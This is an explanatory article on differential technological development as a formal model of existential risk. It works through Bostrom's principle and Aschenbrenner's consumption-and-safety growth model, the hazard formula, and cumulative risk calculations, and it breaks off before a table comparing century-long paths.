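# Differential technological development as a formal model of existential risk

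## What is differential technological development, and how is total existential risk measured?

Differential technological development is the proposal to speed up technologies that reduce the risk of a catastrophe for all of humanity, relative to technologies that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) introduced the term in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways civilisation might destroy itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2019) later built the idea into a mathematical model of economic growth in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and he and the economist Philip Trammell have since rebuilt that model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, dates their current version to January 2026. With a model, one can ask which technologies a society should accelerate and by how much, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe and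 how one adds up risk over time.

### Bostrom's principle

Bostrom starts from the weakness of bans. He argues that somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited means of surveillance. Bans are hardest to enforce on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as in Bostrom's example of ozone-destroying chemicals. But with tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment, a single breach could be terminal.

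Governments and funders still have some influence over the speed and order in which technologies develop. Bostrom wants them to use it to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, he wants defences in place before many independent powers acquire offensive capabilities, since a widely shared technology is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology, he would promote research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considers developments that help attack and defence equally "neutral" from a security perspective, unless they are the work of countries "we identify as responsible".

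Whether a technology should be sped up can depend on which other technologies are coming. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human level, among the technologies worth promoting, although in the same paper he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes of extinction. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that developing it early could shorten the time between dangerous nanotechnology and working defences against it. He thought early nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

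Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the version given in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's arguments, "development" replaces the 2002 definition's "implementation", and the principle singles out technologies that raise existential risk. *Differential technological development*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes another passage, in which Bostrom asks readers to attend to the "relative speed" of different technologies.

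The comparison needs specifying, because a defensive technology can advance faster than before and still fall behind the threat. Suppose vaccine research and pathogen engineering both advance at 2% a year. A funding programme then raises vaccine research to 3%, but the methods it produces raise pathogen engineering to 4%. Bostrom also gives no figure for how large a lead defence needs, and one year might be enough against some weapons but not others.

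Holding back a dangerous technology usually means giving up some income or cures too. Bostrom's rule of thumb for moral action, called "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential disaster. Anyone who followed it strictly would give up almost anything for safety. But he offers it only as a rough guide and grants that other moral aims exist, so a finance ministry could not use it to set a budget.

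A much more recent version of the idea has the same gap. In the lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, May 2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh wrote the probability of extinction as a function that rises with dangerous capability and falls with defensive capacity. On his account, risk worsens when dangerous capability grows faster than defence. This is close to Bostrom's principle written in symbols. But Leigh does not specify the function's form, so nobody can work out from it how much extra defence would offset a given rise in danger.

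### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes extinction, permanent technological stagnation even if nobody dies, and a stable world dictatorship that realises only a small part of that potential.

The growth models define existential catastrophe more narrowly, as a permanent fall of welfare to about zero. Aschenbrenner assumes that utility, the economist's measure of how well people's lives go, is zero forever after a catastrophe. He regards this as exactly right for extinction and as a fair approximation for most other cases, such as a war that permanently sends humanity back to the Stone Age. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) likewise mean extinction or an equally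 complete and permanent loss of human welfare. The definition excludes disasters from which humanity can recover, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population and left the rest to rebuild.

Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that his model also does not cover an irreversible spread of global authoritarianism. This omission simplifies the mathematics, because the world is then either intact or finished, but it can change how a technology is assessed. Bostrom recommends surveillance as a broad means of reducing risk, since it helps governments enforce regulation, but he warns in the same paper that advanced surveillance could make a repressive world government immune to revolt. A model that counts only the fall of welfare to zero would include the benefit of surveillance but not this danger. Anyone who applies the models to a technology that concentrates power has to weigh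 the danger of lasting tyranny separately.

### From yearly hazard to the chance of survival

The basic quantity in the models is the hazard rate, δ, which is the probability per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The rate is conditional because humanity can suffer such a catastrophe only once.

If the hazard rate were 0.1% a year, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate, the chance of getting through one year would be 0.999. The chance of getting through a hundred years would be 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. When the yearly hazard rates are small, the chance of getting through the whole period is approximately e^(−H), where e is about 2.718 and H is the sum of the yearly rates. This also works if the hazard changes from year to year. For a hundred years at 0.1%, H is 0.1, and e^(−0.1) is again about 90.5%.

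The models treat time as continuous, so the sum becomes an integral, the area under the curve of the hazard rate. Extended over all future time, it is the cumulative risk X:

X = ∫ δ(t) dt, from t = 0 (today) to infinity

survival probability = e^(−X)

"Total existential risk" here means X, which is not a probability and can be larger than 1. When X is small, it is close to the probability that a catastrophe ever happens. For example, an X of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe. When X is large, it is much larger than that probability, and an X of 3 still leaves about a 5% chance of survival. Lowering X always raises the chance of survival, and lowering it by 1 multiplies that chance by about 2.7.

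If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year forever, X grows by 0.1 every century without limit, so the survival probability approaches zero. It is about 37% after a thousand years and about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. Any constant hazard above zero, however low, makes catastrophe certain eventually. But if the hazard starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% of its current value every year, X adds up to 0.1 over the infinite future. The chance that no catastrophe ever happens is then 90.5%, the same as the chance of surviving one century at the constant rate.

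The hazard has to fall fast enough, not just fall. In the last path in this table, it starts at 0.1% and falls to half that level after 100 years, a third after 200 and a quarter after 300.

| Hazard rate, starting at 0.1% a year | Survival after 100 years | X over all future time | Chance that no catastrophe ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 90.5% | infinite | 0 |
| Falls 1% a year | 93.9% | 0.1 | 90.5% |
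| Half after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 93.3% | infinite | 0 |

The hazard approaches zero on both falling paths, and after a century the two are hard to tell apart. Yet civilisation probably lasts on the faster-falling path and is doomed on the slower one, where X is infinite. An infinite X means that civilisation will end at some point, but it doesn't determine when. On the slower path, the chance of survival takes about 100,000 years to drop to a half.

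A constant hazard is the awkward case for policy, because a society that froze its technology would also freeze its existing hazard and face it forever. Stagnation would be safe only if no risky technology existed yet. In the abstract of a December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) contrast their work with earlier studies in which stagnation is perfectly safe.

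The survival probability in these models covers only catastrophes that people cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 per year, hundreds of times smaller than the hazard in the example, and they leave it out. In a sense they have to, because even a hazard that small, if it never fell, would add up to an infinite X over an infinite future.

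Published guesses about existential risk are easy to convert into these units. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of catastrophe over the coming century, which corresponds to 0.18 of cumulative risk, or an average hazard of about 0.18% a year. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He set no time limit, so his figure covers the whole future and implies an X of at least 0.29. Both figures are personal judgements, and Bostrom's also includes tyranny and stagnation, so it can't be used directly in the models.

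Ranking policies by X also gives a different order from ranking them by today's hazard rate. For example, a policy might double the hazard to 0.2% for twenty years, after which it returns to 0.1% and falls by 2% a year. The first twenty years contribute 0.04 to X and the years afterwards contribute 0.05, for a total of 0.09. This is slightly lower than the 0.1 for a path on which the hazard starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% a year, even though the policy makes the first twenty years more dangerous.

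They might also object that the sum, X, has no discount for time, so a catastrophe next year counts the same as one in the year 3000. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, slides for a conference talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) grant that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down even where faster progress would lower X. The people in Aschenbrenner's model are impatient and choose between consumption and safety with their own near future in mind, whereas X measures risk for an observer who cares about the long run.

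### Consumption, safety and elasticity

To connect the hazard rate with technology, Aschenbrenner divides the economy into consumption and safety. Consumption output is the goods and services that people enjoy, and consumption technology is the stock of ideas for producing them. Producing more of them can create danger through more carbon emissions, more powerful AI, and more biotechnology that could be used for harm. Safety output is whatever reduces the hazard rate, and safety technology is the stock of ideas for producing it. His examples include pollution control, treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, laboratory protection that keeps an engineered pathogen from escaping, and more reliable locks on nuclear weapons, which make an accidental war less likely. "Technology" here covers more than devices, so a better way of verifying an arms agreement would count as progress in safety.

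Aschenbrenner presents this division as a formal version of Bostrom's principle, in which the hazard rate rises with consumption output and falls with safety output. The later papers with Trammell model a general level of technology and a policy choice about how much of it to use. They also separate the danger of having a technology from the danger of developing it. All of these papers measure total risk in the same way.

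Leigh's function lacked a number for how strongly danger responds to each kind of output. Economists express such responses as elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. For example, if 1% more consumption output raises the hazard rate from 0.1% to 0.1005% a year, the hazard rate has risen by 0.5% of its previous value, so its elasticity with respect to consumption output is 0.5. Even a small elasticity can raise the hazard rate substantially if the economy grows enough. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 and safety output does not change, doubling consumption output raises the hazard rate by 41%, and increasing consumption output a hundredfold multiplies the hazard rate by ten.

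## How does the model turn the idea into an equation?

The 2019 model describes how people in a growing economy produce consumption and safety output, and then how these two outputs determine the hazard rate. Aschenbrenner developed the hazard formula himself but took the production side almost unchanged from *Life and Growth*, where the economist Charles Jones (2016) used it to study technologies that save or endanger lives.

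### Workers, scientists and ideas

Everyone in the model is either a worker, who makes goods, or a scientist, who finds new ideas. Both can work in either the consumption sector or the safety sector. Society therefore has to decide how many people become scientists and how to divide each group between the sectors.

The two sectors can be part of the same industry. Jones (2010) pointed out in an early draft of *Life and Growth* that researchers can make a new car engine more powerful or less polluting. Their work on power would count towards consumption and their work on pollution towards safety.

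Scientists add to the stocks of consumption ideas, A, and safety ideas, B:

new consumption ideas per year = S_A^λ · A^φ

new safety ideas per year = S_B^λ · B^φ

S_A and S_B are the numbers of scientists in the two sectors. The exponent λ, which is above 0 and at most 1, determines how much adding scientists helps. If λ is 0.5, four times as many scientists find only twice as many ideas per year. The exponent φ, which is below 1, determines how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If φ is 0.5, quadrupling the stock of ideas doubles the number of new ideas per year, so the stock's percentage growth rate halves. A fixed number of scientists can keep finding ideas forever, but the percentage growth of technology slows down, and keeping it steady takes more and more scientists.

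Each idea is the design for one variety of good, and one worker can make one unit of any variety. Total consumption output is a sum over all the varieties:

C = [sum of x_i^(1/(1+α))]^(1+α)

Here x_i is the amount of variety i, and α is a positive number that measures how much variety adds to output. The L_C workers in the consumption sector do best by spreading themselves evenly over the A varieties, which gives x_i = L_C/A for each one. The sum is then A · (L_C/A)^(1/(1+α)), and raising it to the power 1+α leaves a much simpler expression. The same steps work for safety output, for which H stands from now on:

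C = A^α · L_C

H = B^α · L_H

Doubling the workers in a sector doubles its output. Doubling the ideas multiplies its output by 2^α without any extra workers, because any number of people can use an idea at once.

The numbers α, λ and φ are the same in both sectors. In a later draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013) explains that he made the sectors as alike as possible so that readers could see where his results came from. In Aschenbrenner's model, the assumption also means that safety is no harder to invent or produce than consumption, so any built-in advantage danger has over protection must come from the hazard formula.

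### The hazard formula

The formula is

δ = δ̄ · C^ε · H^(−β)

The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. The exponents are elasticities, with ε measuring how strongly consumption output raises the hazard rate and β measuring how strongly safety output lowers it. Aschenbrenner assumes this form and does not derive it from data on actual risks.

In his simulations, he sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3, which he describes as reasonable values for illustration. With these numbers, doubling consumption output raises the hazard rate by 32%, while doubling safety output lowers it by 19%. Each halving of the hazard rate through safety alone takes about ten times as much safety output, so no finite amount brings the rate to zero.

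### When only the ratio matters

Aschenbrenner's claim that his model "formalizes the idea of 'differential technological development'" suggests a hazard rate that depends only on the ratio of C to H. To see whether it does, one can split C^ε into C^β and C^(ε−β), and combine the first part with H:

δ = δ̄ · (C/H)^β · C^(ε−β)

If ε and β are equal, the exponent on the last factor is zero, so that factor equals 1 and the hazard rate depends only on C/H. Otherwise, the hazard rate also depends on the size of the economy. The difference ε − β is the scale effect.

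The table follows an economy that starts with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and grows while C/H stays the same.

| Size of the economy | ε = 0.3, β = 0.4 | ε = β | ε = 0.4, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial size | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| 10 times larger | 0.079% | 0.100% | 0.126% |
| 100 times larger | 0.063% | 0.100% | 0.158% |

The model therefore only partly formalises Bostrom's principle. The ratio of safety output to consumption output always matters, because at any given level of consumption output, more safety output means less danger. But with Aschenbrenner's illustrative numbers, a society could increase safety output in proportion to consumption output and still become less safe. To hold its hazard at 0.1% while consumption output grew tenfold, it would need about 21.5 times as much safety output. Bostrom's principle concerns only the relative speed of technologies, so it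 doesn't include this scale effect.

### How fast safety has to grow

For policy it is easier to work with growth rates. Taking logarithms of the hazard formula turns the product into a sum:

ln δ = ln δ̄ + ε · ln C − β · ln H

The rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate, and δ̄ is constant, so

g_δ = ε · g_C − β · g_H

where g_δ, g_C and g_H are the growth rates of the hazard rate, consumption output and safety output. The hazard rate stays constant when the two terms on the right are equal, which gives the break-even rule:

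g_H = (ε/β) · g_C

In Aschenbrenner's simulations, consumption per person grows about 1% a year around the present and population also grows 1%, so total consumption output grows about 2%. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, safety output has to grow 2.67% a year to keep the hazard from rising. If safety output also grows 2%, the hazard rises 0.2% a year and doubles in about 350 years.

This supplies the number missing from Andrew Leigh's account, in which risk worsens when dangerous capability grows faster than defence. In Aschenbrenner's formula, comparing the two growth rates is the right test only if ε equals β. With the illustrative numbers, if safety output grew at 2.5% a year and consumption output at 2%, the hazard would still rise by 0.05% a year. If the values of ε and β were swapped, the hazard would not rise even if safety output grew at only 1.5% a year.

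Breaking even is also not enough for long-run survival, because a constant hazard adds up to an infinite cumulative risk. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% and consumption output grows at 2% a year forever. If safety output grows at 3%, the hazard falls by 0.1% a year, X is 1 and the chance that no catastrophe ever happens is 37%. If safety output grows at 4%, X is 0.25 and the chance is 78%. Whether a society could keep safety output growing faster than consumption output depends on how it divides its people between the sectors.

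### Why outputs and not just technologies

The hazard formula contains C and H, not A and B. The production equations show what that means for the ratio:

C/H = (A/B)^α · (L_C/L_H)

The first factor compares technologies, as Bostrom does. The second compares numbers of workers. A society can therefore make itself safer without inventing anything.

In Aschenbrenner's simulation, about 95% of workers are in the consumption sector today and the hazard rate is about 0.1%. If society moved another 5% of all workers into safety, the safety workforce would double and the consumption workforce would shrink by about 5%. With his values of ε and β, the hazard rate would fall to about 0.08%. Nearly all of that drop comes from the extra safety output, because the cut in consumption output alone lowers the hazard rate by only 2%. Better safety ideas alone would have the same effect if they raised output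 per safety worker to about 2.15 times its old level.

The model uses outputs because most of the dangers Aschenbrenner has in mind come from doing things on a large scale. For example, knowing how to burn fuel causes no emissions until someone burns it. Protection works the same way, since a design for a safer laboratory can't keep pathogens from escaping until somebody builds the laboratory and runs it properly.

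Modelling dangerous technology as a consumption good fits some dangers better than others. Nuclear weapons are one of Aschenbrenner's main examples, but people don't enjoy consuming them, and *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a post on possible extensions of the model, asks whether they are well modelled this way. The formula can still cover them if arsenals tend to grow with the economy. A discovery that is dangerous to make, even if nobody ever uses it, needs a different model.

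### Why totals and not amounts per person

C and H are also totals for the whole world. Aschenbrenner argues that the climate responds to total emissions, that the risk of an engineered pathogen escaping depends on how much hazardous biotechnology exists altogether, and that the risk of nuclear winter depends on the total number of weapons. He treats spending on protection the same way.

This is how population enters the hazard rate. Writing N for population, and c and h for consumption and safety output per person, the formula becomes

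δ = δ̄ · N^(ε−β) · c^ε · h^(−β)

If the population doubles while consumption and safety output per person stay the same, the hazard rises by about 7% with ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3. The hazard wouldn't change if it depended only on amounts per person.

Amounts per person make sense for seat belts, because each belt protects only its wearer and twice as many people need twice as many belts. An arms treaty protects everybody, and each person is still just as well protected if the population doubles. This is a strong reason to use totals when the danger is to humanity as a whole. But it doesn't settle whether ε is larger or smaller than β, which determines whether a larger population makes the world more or less dangerous.

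### What the model adds to Jones

Jones was mainly interested in the deaths of individuals. His life-saving goods include medicines, airbags, lifeguards at swimming pools and pollution scrubbers in coal plants, and the mortality rate of a person who buys an amount h of them is

δ = h^(−β)

Consumption does not appear in this formula. In the main model of the 2013 draft, as Jones sets it out, consumption raises mortality only indirectly, by using workers and scientists who could have been making life-saving goods. If society keeps a fixed fraction of its workers and scientists in the life-saving sector, mortality falls towards zero as ideas accumulate.

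Aschenbrenner changed the hazard in three ways. It is now a catastrophe for everyone at once, it depends on totals, and it rises with consumption output. The last change matters most for differential technological development, because without it the model would have no risk-increasing technology to hold back. It also means that a fixed effort on safety is no longer guaranteed to be enough eventually.

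The idea that progress itself might kill people was not new, though. Jones opens the same draft with a simpler "Russian roulette" model, in which research usually raises consumption but has a small chance of killing the person who does it. In the 2010 draft, Jones says that the death rate in a similar model could represent an existential risk to the entire economy. These models have no safety technology, so the only way to be safer is to slow down or stop. Aschenbrenner's model includes both the danger and safety technology, and it ties the danger to production instead of research.

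### A fixed share of consumption

Economists who study catastrophes had often assumed that protection costs a constant share of income. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) considers a society that faces several types of catastrophe, such as nuclear terrorism or a "mega-virus". Each type strikes at a known average rate that does not change as the economy grows, and each strike permanently reduces consumption by some fraction. Society can eliminate a type by paying a permanent tax on consumption. If eliminating one type costs 20% of consumption and eliminating another costs 10%, paying for both leaves 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of consumption.

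Martin and Pindyck use this set-up to show that it can be a mistake to avert every catastrophe, even if each one looks worth averting on its own. Each tax leaves people poorer, so the next one hurts more. A constant percentage cost keeps that problem manageable. They acknowledge in a footnote that it also makes the same catastrophe cheaper to avert, in absolute terms, when the economy is small.

Aschenbrenner objects that the assumption holds only in a special case. In his formula, spending a fixed share on safety keeps C/H constant as the economy grows, but this keeps the hazard constant only if ε equals β. The comparison with Martin and Pindyck is loose, since their catastrophes can recur and do not end civilisation, and their taxes eliminate a danger completely. Still, the difference in the safety effort required is large. With Aschenbrenner's illustrative numbers, and technology advancing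 equally in both sectors, a society that starts with 5% of its workers in safety would need about 10% there to keep the hazard at its starting level once consumption output had grown tenfold.

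## What happens to risk if the share of effort spent on safety never changes?

If society keeps the same share of its people in safety forever, whether the hazard rises or falls in the long run depends only on whether ε or β is larger. Aschenbrenner works out this case first and calls it the "rule of thumb" allocation. It holds three fractions constant: the share of the population who are scientists, the share of scientists who work on consumption, and the share of workers who work on consumption. He compares it to the fixed saving rate in Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, which gave economists a simple benchmark before they asked how much people would choose to save.

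*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) mentions two real proposals to give safety a share of resources. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of its compute on aligning superintelligence, and in 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had secured by then, so it was a fixed amount. The 2024 proposal is a fixed share in Aschenbrenner's sense, because the amount spent on safety grows with the budget. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share supports twice as much safety research after half a year.

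### How fast the hazard grows

Scientists add S_A^λ · A^φ new consumption ideas per year. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of consumption technology:

g_A = S_A^λ / A^(1−φ)

If population grows at the rate n and the shares are fixed, the number of scientists also grows at n, so the top of this fraction grows at λn. The bottom grows at (1−φ)g_A. Technology can grow at a steady rate only if the two are equal, which gives

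g_A = λn/(1−φ)

Safety technology obeys the same equation and therefore ends up growing at the same rate. Output per worker grows α times as fast as technology, so with fixed shares, output per person in both sectors grows at

g = αλn/(1−φ) = R · n

The research scale effect, R = αλ/(1−φ), is the long-run percentage growth in output per person for each 1% of population growth. It is 1.8 in Aschenbrenner's simulation. The examples below mostly use an R of 1, so if population grows 1% a year, output per person also grows 1% a year.

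Total output in each sector grows at g + n. Putting that into the growth formula for the hazard rate gives

g_δ = ε(g + n) − β(g + n) = (ε − β)(g + n)

This result does not depend on the size of the safety share. Suppose 5% of workers and 5% of scientists work on safety, and society permanently doubles both shares. With R = 1, safety output eventually becomes four times as large as it would have been, because there are twice as many safety workers and each produces twice as much. With ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the hazard ends up about 37% lower than it would have been. But it still grows at the old rate, so the doubling delays any given level of hazard by about 230 years.

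### Three cases

The table assumes that g and n are both 1% and that the hazard starts at 0.1% a year.

| | Growth of the hazard per year | Survival after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3, β = 0.4 | −0.2% | 91.3% | 72.9% | 64.9% | 60.7% |
| ε = β | 0 | 90.5% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0 |
| ε = 0.4, β = 0.3 | +0.2% | 89.5% | 42.4% | 4.1% | 0 |

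If ε is smaller than β, the hazard falls by a constant percentage every year and X is finite. X equals the starting hazard divided by the rate of decline, which is 0.1%/0.2%, or 0.5. Aschenbrenner calls humanity's future "bright" in this case, because even a society that never increases its safety share has a chance of lasting. With these numbers, the chance of catastrophe is still 39%. If the gap between ε and β were 0.05 instead of 0.1, X would be 1 and the chance of catastrophe would be 63%.

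If ε equals β, the hazard stays at 0.1% and catastrophe is eventually certain. If ε is larger, the hazard grows without limit and catastrophe comes sooner. Half of all such civilisations would be gone after about 435 years, compared with about 690 at a constant hazard.

The probability of surviving the first century is nearly the same in all three cases, between 89.5% and 91.3%, so someone who cared only about the next hundred years would have little reason to ask which case we are in.

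A century of data wouldn't settle it either, because the formula describes a long run that may take centuries to arrive. With the λ of 0.3 and 1% population growth in Aschenbrenner's simulation, a technology growth rate near its long-run value takes about 230 years to close half of the remaining gap. Before the long run arrives, safety output might grow faster than consumption output even with fixed shares, perhaps because safety research started from a small stock of ideas. If it grew fast enough, the hazard would fall for a while even with ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, then start rising again as the growth rates converged.

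The hazard grows exponentially partly because the formula assumes constant elasticities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and extinction risk from advanced AI, uses two milder formulas. In one, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the hazard, so the hazard rises linearly when consumption grows at a steady rate. In the other, the hazard rises towards a ceiling. Either would give civilisation more time than an exponential rise from the same starting point. But in both, the hazard never falls as consumption grows, so catastrophe is still eventually certain unless something else lowers the hazard.

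The certainty also depends on the danger lasting forever. In Gan's model, the danger ends when AI reaches a fixed level of capability, which takes 18 months at full speed, so X is finite even though the hazard rises with capability. X can still be large. Gan's main scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed with 5% of compute going to safety.

### The most that safety work can do

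A society whose hazard is rising could move more of its people into safety work, but their share can't exceed 100%, so this can speed up the growth of safety output only temporarily. Once nearly everyone works on safety, the number of safety workers grows at rate n and output per worker grows at rate R · n, so total safety output grows at rate (1 + R)n.

Consumption output must grow at n just to keep consumption per person constant. If society asks for no more than that, the hazard grows at

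g_δ = εn − β(1 + R)n = [(ε − β) − βR] · n

Population growth raises the hazard through the scale effect, ε − β, and lowers it by providing more safety researchers, which is the βR term. The scale effect wins if

(ε − β)/β > R

or, equivalently, if ε is more than 1 + R times β. The hazard then grows even when nearly everyone works on safety and nobody gets any richer.

In the model, consumption per person can stay constant even as nearly everyone leaves the consumption sector, because the remaining workers keep getting more productive. With R = 1 and 1% population growth, the shares of workers and scientists in consumption can fall by 0.5% a year forever without lowering consumption per person.

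With β = 0.3 and R = 1, the limit is at ε = 0.6:

| ε | Safety share fixed | Nearly everyone in safety, consumption per person constant |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Hazard falls, survival possible | Hazard falls, survival possible |
| 0.3 | Hazard constant, catastrophe certain | Hazard falls, survival possible |
| Between 0.3 and 0.6 | Hazard rises, catastrophe certain | Hazard falls, survival possible |
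| 0.6 | Hazard rises, catastrophe certain | Hazard constant, catastrophe certain |
| Above 0.6 | Hazard rises, catastrophe certain | Hazard rises, catastrophe certain |

The middle row uses Aschenbrenner's illustrative ε of 0.4. At that value, the hazard grows by 0.2% a year with a fixed share and falls by 0.2% a year with the extreme safety effort. Whether people would choose to shift that much effort depends on how much they value their lives relative to extra consumption.

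Aschenbrenner concludes that society in the bottom row is doomed whatever it does. He compares this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. Perhaps the world is too fragile, and research too hard, for any of them to last.

He finds this case "surprisingly possible" and gives three numerical examples, using a range for R of 1/2 to 2 from earlier research. His two examples for R = 1/2 are correct. If ε is 3/4, any β below 1/2 is beyond the limit, and if ε is 1/2, any β below 1/3 is. His example for R = 2 is slightly off. He gives ε = 3/2 and β = 1/2 as values beyond the limit, but (3/2 − 1/2)/(1/2) is exactly 2, which is on the boundary. There, the best path in his model has consumption per person levelling off and the hazard settling at a constant. Catastrophe is still certain, so the mistake does not change his conclusion.

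### Cutting consumption or stopping population growth

Cutting consumption helps only for a while. Suppose ε = 0.7, β = 0.3 and R = 1, so that the hazard grows by 0.1% a year despite the extreme safety effort. If everyone halved their consumption, the hazard would fall by 38%, but it would return to its old level in about 485 years. To keep the hazard from growing, consumption per person would have to fall by 0.14% a year forever, and for survival to be possible it would have to fall even faster. Consumption that shrinks by a constant percentage each year would eventually reach the very low level below which Aschenbrenner assumes people would rather be dead.

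Aschenbrenner argues that stopping population growth would give only temporary relief, even though it would remove the scale effect. Safety technology would stop growing too, he says, and the hazard would stay at a constant high level until catastrophe came.

This does not follow from his own equations. Even with a constant number of scientists, safety technology keeps growing, just not exponentially. In the long run it grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−φ)), where t is time. If consumption output stays constant, the hazard falls in proportion to

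t^(−αβ/(1−φ))

X is finite if αβ/(1−φ) is greater than 1. With the simulation's values of α = 1, φ = 5/6 and β = 0.3, this ratio is 1.8. So if ε were 0.9, which is beyond the limit for these values, the hazard would rise forever with a growing population but could fall quickly enough to keep X finite with a constant one. If the hazard were initially 0.1% and safety technology were initially growing at 1.8% a year, X would be about 0.42 and the chance of survival about 66%.

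Nobody would ever get richer, and it would not always work. If β were 0.15, for example, αβ/(1−φ) would be 0.9 and X would be infinite. But Aschenbrenner proves only that society is doomed if population keeps growing exponentially, so his claim that it is doomed whatever it does is too strong.

The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's later model does allow for slow growth of this kind. They find that when technology grows as a power of time, survival is possible only if the exponent is high enough. With the values in their simulation and a planner who adjusts safety policy along the way, the exponent has to be above 5.

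A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the 2019 paper, expects that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard would drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. But Aschenbrenner's formula ties the hazard to output rather than invention, so stopping invention alone would not reduce it.

The later model has a limit of its own. It replaces the two sectors with a technology level T, which is the most that people could consume, and a policy choice x, which is the fraction of T that policy lets them consume. The hazard rate is δ̄ · T^a · x^b, where a and b are elasticities. Since consumption is C = T · x, one can replace x with C/T:

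δ = δ̄ · T^(a−b) · C^b

If b is larger than a, better technology lowers the hazard at any given level of consumption, because society can spend all of the gain on safety. Otherwise, better technology can't do this, and catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. They assume that b is larger than a, partly because the speed of growth could not affect the chance of survival if it were not.

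## Which technologies does the ratio say to accelerate?

In the hazard formula, a technology changes the danger only by changing consumption output and safety output. To decide whether to accelerate it, one therefore needs two numbers: the percentage p by which it raises C, and the percentage q by which it raises H. If both are small, the hazard rate changes by

ε · p − β · q per cent

The technology makes the world safer if this is negative, or equivalently if

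q/p > ε/β

With Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, the threshold ε/β is about 1.33. A technology that raises consumption output by 1% then has to raise safety output by more than about 1.33% to lower the hazard. The calculations that follow illustrate the formula and don't estimate real risks, because these values were not measured.

The rule holds the allocation of effort fixed, so the same people keep working in the same sectors after the technology arrives. In practice, a society with better safety technology might move some of its safety workers elsewhere, which would undo part of the gain.

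The table applies the rule to five technologies, first with Aschenbrenner's values and then with the two values swapped.

| Technology | Raises C by | Raises H by | Hazard if ε = 0.4, β = 0.3 | Hazard if ε = 0.3, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 0 | 1% | −0.30% | −0.40% |
| Pure consumption | 1% | 0 | +0.40% | +0.30% |
| Helps both equally | 1% | 1% | +0.10% | −0.10% |
| Helps safety slightly more | 1% | 1.2% | +0.04% | −0.18% |
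| Helps safety much more | 1% | 1.5% | −0.05% | −0.30% |

Whatever the elasticities are, a pure safety technology, such as a better way of verifying an arms treaty, lowers the hazard, and a pure consumption technology raises it. For a technology that does both, the effect can depend on ε and β. Faster computers that made everyone in both sectors 1% more productive would raise the hazard with Aschenbrenner's values and lower it with the values swapped. As the fourth row shows, a technology can raise the hazard even if it helps safety more than consumption.

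A funding programme might add one percentage point to the growth of vaccine research and two points to the growth of pathogen engineering. If vaccines count as safety output and pathogen engineering as consumption output, the programme's q/p is 0.5, which would fail the test with either pair of values.

For large changes, the calculation has to use the exponents in the hazard formula instead of percentages. A technology that doubled consumption output would have to multiply safety output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5, to keep the hazard unchanged.

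The same rule works for cumulative risk. If a technology permanently raises both outputs by fixed percentages, it multiplies the hazard at every later date by the same factor, so X from then on changes by that factor too. This would not hold if the technology also changed how fast later technologies arrive.

Since p and q are percentages of a whole sector's output, the size of each sector matters. Suppose that 95 of every 100 workers make consumption goods and 5 work on safety, and an invention does the work of one extra person in each sector. It raises consumption output by about 1.1% and safety output by 20%, so q/p is 19, far above the threshold. The invention lowers the hazard by about 5%, even though it adds the equivalent of one worker to both sectors.

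### A century on four paths

The growth rates of C and H determine how much risk a society runs over a century. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows at a constant rate g_δ, cumulative risk over the first hundred years is

X = 0.001 · (e^(100·g_δ) − 1)/g_δ

The table compares an economy in which both outputs grow 2% a year with three ways of changing its course. It uses ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3.

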